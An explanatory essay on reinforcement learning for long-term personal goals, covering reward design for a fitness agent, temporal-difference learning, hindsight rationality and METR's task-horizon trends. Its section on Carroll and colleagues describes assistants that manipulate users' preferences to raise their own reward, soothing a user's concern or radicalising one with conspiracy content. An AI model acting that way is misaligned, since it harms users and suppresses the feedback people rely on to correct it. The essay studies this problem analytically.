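Written as an MDP, the fitness goal has these parts:

| Part | In the fitness example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| State | Recent heart rate, sleep, activity and conversations | A wearable device and the chat history |
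| Action | A message, such as a suggestion to try a local gym | The designer, who decides what the agent may do |
| Transition probabilities | How a suggestion changes later sleep, heart rate and replies | A model that the agent learns and keeps correcting |
| Reward | A combination of heart rate, sleep and steps | A neural network that interprets the user's goal and feedback |
| Discount factor | How much next year counts compared with next week | The designer |

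This agent's reward is unusual because it can change, whereas the pebble collector in *Reward is enough* pursues one fixed signal. The user says "improve my fitness", and the network selects which measurements to combine into a reward and how. If she is dissatisfied with the results, her feedback changes the combination.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward for a week starts as 1 point for every thousand steps a day, plus 1 for every hour of sleep a night, minus 0.2 for every beat per minute of resting heart rate.

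| Week | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Heart rate | First reward | Reward if sleep counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 12,000 | 6 | 60 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Rested | 8,000 | 7.5 | 60 | 3.5 | 18.5 |

The agent at first aims for more weeks like the active one. When the user reports that she felt much better in the rested week, the network can rank that week higher either by tripling the weight of sleep or by cutting the weight of steps to 0.3. One beat per minute of heart rate is worth 200 steps a day under the first correction and 667 under the second. The network needs more feedback to determine which correction is right.

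Unlike users of the to-do list software, the user here doesn't have to put a number on each goal before she starts. She only has to react to weeks she has lived through, and the agent learns from the measurements in between. Her satisfaction then becomes the final standard, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that one can treat her feedback as the agent's overall reward. The medical students didn't choose residencies by expected satisfaction alone, so an agent built this way might neglect other things its user values.

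Silver and Sutton argue that trial and error can often correct a badly chosen reward, much as people revise the targets they set for each other when someone games them. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Correction works best when a mistake, such as a tiring week, shows up early and does little harm. They also list income as a possible signal, but if an agent steered someone towards the best-paid career, she might need ten years to find out that income was the wrong reward.

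### A payout after ten years

Some goals bring hardly any reward until the end. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel gives the example of a founder who may sell a company for a billion dollars after ten years. He asks how an AI system could learn from a reward that arrives so rarely.

Sutton's answer is *temporal-difference learning*, a method he helped to invent. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state and corrects it after every step, without waiting for the final outcome. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and this increase immediately reinforces the moves that led to it. In the same way, a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of eventual success, and this added confidence rewards the steps that produced the progress.

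After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the simplest version of the update is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a founder has a prototype but no customers, and values this state at $10 million. A year later she has spent $1 million and signed her first large customer, a state she values at $30 million. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error in millions of dollars is −1 + 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of having a prototype rises from 10 to 11.6. She also becomes more inclined to repeat whatever won the customer, although the company has earned nothing yet. If she spends another $1 million the next year and the customer leaves, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 11.6 − 30 = −20.56,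 and the value of having a customer falls to about 27.9.

The error has the same form as "reward plus points" in the to-do list, except that V is an estimate instead of the exact value. If the estimates were correct, the error would average zero under the policy being followed. The method therefore reinforces progress only when it is better than expected.

The founder also needs a way to estimate the 10 and the 30. Suppose all her estimates start at zero, and a company moves from idea to prototype to customers to profit. The only reward is 1,000, from the sale at the end. Her first successful company raises the value of the profit stage to 100 and leaves the others at zero. The second raises the customer stage to 9, and the third raises the prototype stage to 0.81. The idea stage gains value only with the fourth success, which takes forty years even if every company succeeds. Faster versions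 of the method pass a reward back over several stages at once, but they still need some outcomes to learn from.

A chess program can form its estimates by playing millions of games, but a founder has to borrow most of hers from other people's companies or carry them over from similar situations. Sutton says in the interview that researchers have no good automatic methods for making what a system learns in one state transfer well to another. When rewards are scarce, he says, an agent still learns from everything it observes. A founder sees every day how customers respond, which improves her model of what her actions lead to even if no payout arrives. Temporal-difference learning explains how a distant reward can guide today's work, provided the learner already has reasonable estimates or enough experience to form them.

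### A life that doesn't repeat

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) objects that the usual theory assumes repetition. Researchers typically let an agent practise in an environment that they can reset or where it can revisit earlier states, then evaluate the finished policy by its average return over many attempts. In life, nobody can revisit an earlier state, if only because they remember what has happened since. Without resets or some way of undoing past actions, nobody can estimate the expected sum of rewards from the starting state.

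A modeller can reply that similar situations recur, so a fitness agent may treat every Monday after a bad night as the same state. Bowling and Elelimy also let an agent group histories like this, but they don't assume that the groups have the Markov property. The world is too complex for any agent to represent fully, so to the agent, the world will seem to keep changing unpredictably.

They propose to judge agents by *hindsight rationality* instead. At each time t, an evaluator takes the situation the agent has actually reached and compares two expected returns over a limited future. One is the return from how the agent behaves, G(agent), and the other is the return from a systematic change in its behaviour, G(change). The regret for not making the change is the average difference:

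regret = (1/T) × Σ [Gₜ(change) − Gₜ(agent)]

Suppose the agent could have suggested a walk every day. Over three weeks, this change would have had expected returns of 11, 12 and 11, compared with 10, 12 and 9 for what the agent did, so the average weekly regret is (1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1. An agent is rational in hindsight if its average regret for every change under consideration approaches zero over time. It can estimate the returns it would have had under a change by sometimes choosing at random and adjusting for the probability of each choice.

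This standard suits daily advice, but it gives little weight to irreversible mistakes. If someone enters a career worth 100 less than the alternative and then does as well as possible each year, the mistake adds only 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 to her average regret after forty years. If her life never ended, that contribution would shrink toward zero. Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure doesn't rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. Random trials are also much harder to run for careers than for walks.

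They keep the reward hypothesis and still assume that a goal satisfies all five axioms. They reject only the claim that an agent can find the best policy for that goal and then stop learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction. The first dogma is modelling environments in detail while neglecting agents. The second is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, rather than as continual adaptation. The paper recommends abandoning both. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis, which the paper recommends treating with more nuance, but not abandoning, because of the five axioms. David Abel, one of the paper's three authors, also helped prove the theorem behind those axioms.

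Silver and Sutton would agree with much of this, because their agents never stop learning, and they call for new ways to estimate values from long, unfinished streams. The objection is a stronger argument against the guarantees of a textbook MDP than against their approach. A fitness agent could still give good advice, but nobody could promise its user that the advice would approach the best possible plan for her life.

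### Agents that change their users' preferences

An agent that works with someone for months can also change what she wants. In the earlier examples of changing values, people chose to take a job or have a child. Here the agent makes the choices, and its reward may be her later satisfaction.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a user with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than constantly encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

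To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic reward MDP*. It adds to the state s a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities become

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action a can change both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same action can therefore have several rewards, and someone has to decide which of them counts.

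In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob gives each such recommendation −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each one +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, ten recommendations in a row have these totals:

| Whose judgement counts | Ten recommendations | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 0 |
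| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard training of chatbots on human ratings is closer to the last row, because people rate an answer after reading it. Both comparisons are simplified, and the examples show what a perfect optimiser would do, not how often existing systems do it.

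The numbers alone don't establish that only the original Bob should count, because they could also describe someone who hates her first run and loves every later one. In that case, the influence looks like good coaching. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that retelling an example with a different story can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. As with Aneri's choice between police and conservation work, adding the person's values to the state doesn't settle which values should count.

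Scoring everything by the user's first preferences has other drawbacks. It can lock in a preference she would have outgrown, such as an unhealthy way of thinking that a therapy chatbot encourages. It also doesn't always stop the assistant from influencing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into a life he would rate −10 at every step.

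Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find flaws in all of them. Under the most cautious, the agent's behaviour must be rated at least as highly as having no agent by every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. The reluctant runner's case has the same numbers, so her coach could not suggest a run under it either.

A longer planning horizon can make influence more attractive. Suppose a user rates an honest coach at 6 a month. An agent that persuades her to care less about fitness first loses 20 points of satisfaction, but then gets 8 a month. After H months the honest coach has a total of 6H and the persuader has 8H − 20, so persuasion scores higher if the agent plans more than ten months ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite cases with two reward functions and a permanent change from one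 to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than any average the agent could get without it, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon.

Short horizons aren't safe either. Clickbait raises a user's interest today but lowers her trust later, so only an agent that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

This is a serious problem for a reward that depends on feedback. Silver and Sutton expect an agent to notice when its behaviour causes concern or distress and to change course, but an agent that soothes the user's concern removes the signal it should respond to. Her heart rate data would still be accurate, but her feedback determines how much heart rate counts. She could protect herself from this kind of persuasion by fixing a minimum weight for heart rate in advance, but that would bind her to her present view. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic,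 because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### Long tasks and open-ended goals in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long a person takes to do them. It updated its results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, agents would be able to complete tasks that take a person a full working year by the middle of 2028, and ten working years by the middle of 2029.

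Those tasks may not be typical of ordinary work. The commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks, and that the gap arises because benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals at work often change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether a job was done well.

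The gap is clearest where a task requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

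One explanation is that reinforcement learning works efficiently only when the reward comes from automatic feedback, such as a program that passes or fails a test. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues this in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Newsroom America mentions two separate obstacles, that success may be ill-defined or may take a long time to confirm. The fitness and Spanish goals mainly face the second, because a resting heart rate or an exam result is easy to check but may take months to change. Value estimates can help with that delay, as they do for the founder.

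Satisfaction with a life can take years to emerge and is hard to measure, and better value estimates solve only the problem of delay. People can report how satisfied they are, and an agent can learn from their reports. The essay *Infinite midwit* therefore goes too far when it concludes that nobody can train the kind of intelligence needed for "How do I live a good life?", its example of a question that it isn't clear anyone has answered. But a higher rating after five years could mean that the agent had improved the user's life or that it had lowered her standards, and the rating alone wouldn't show which.
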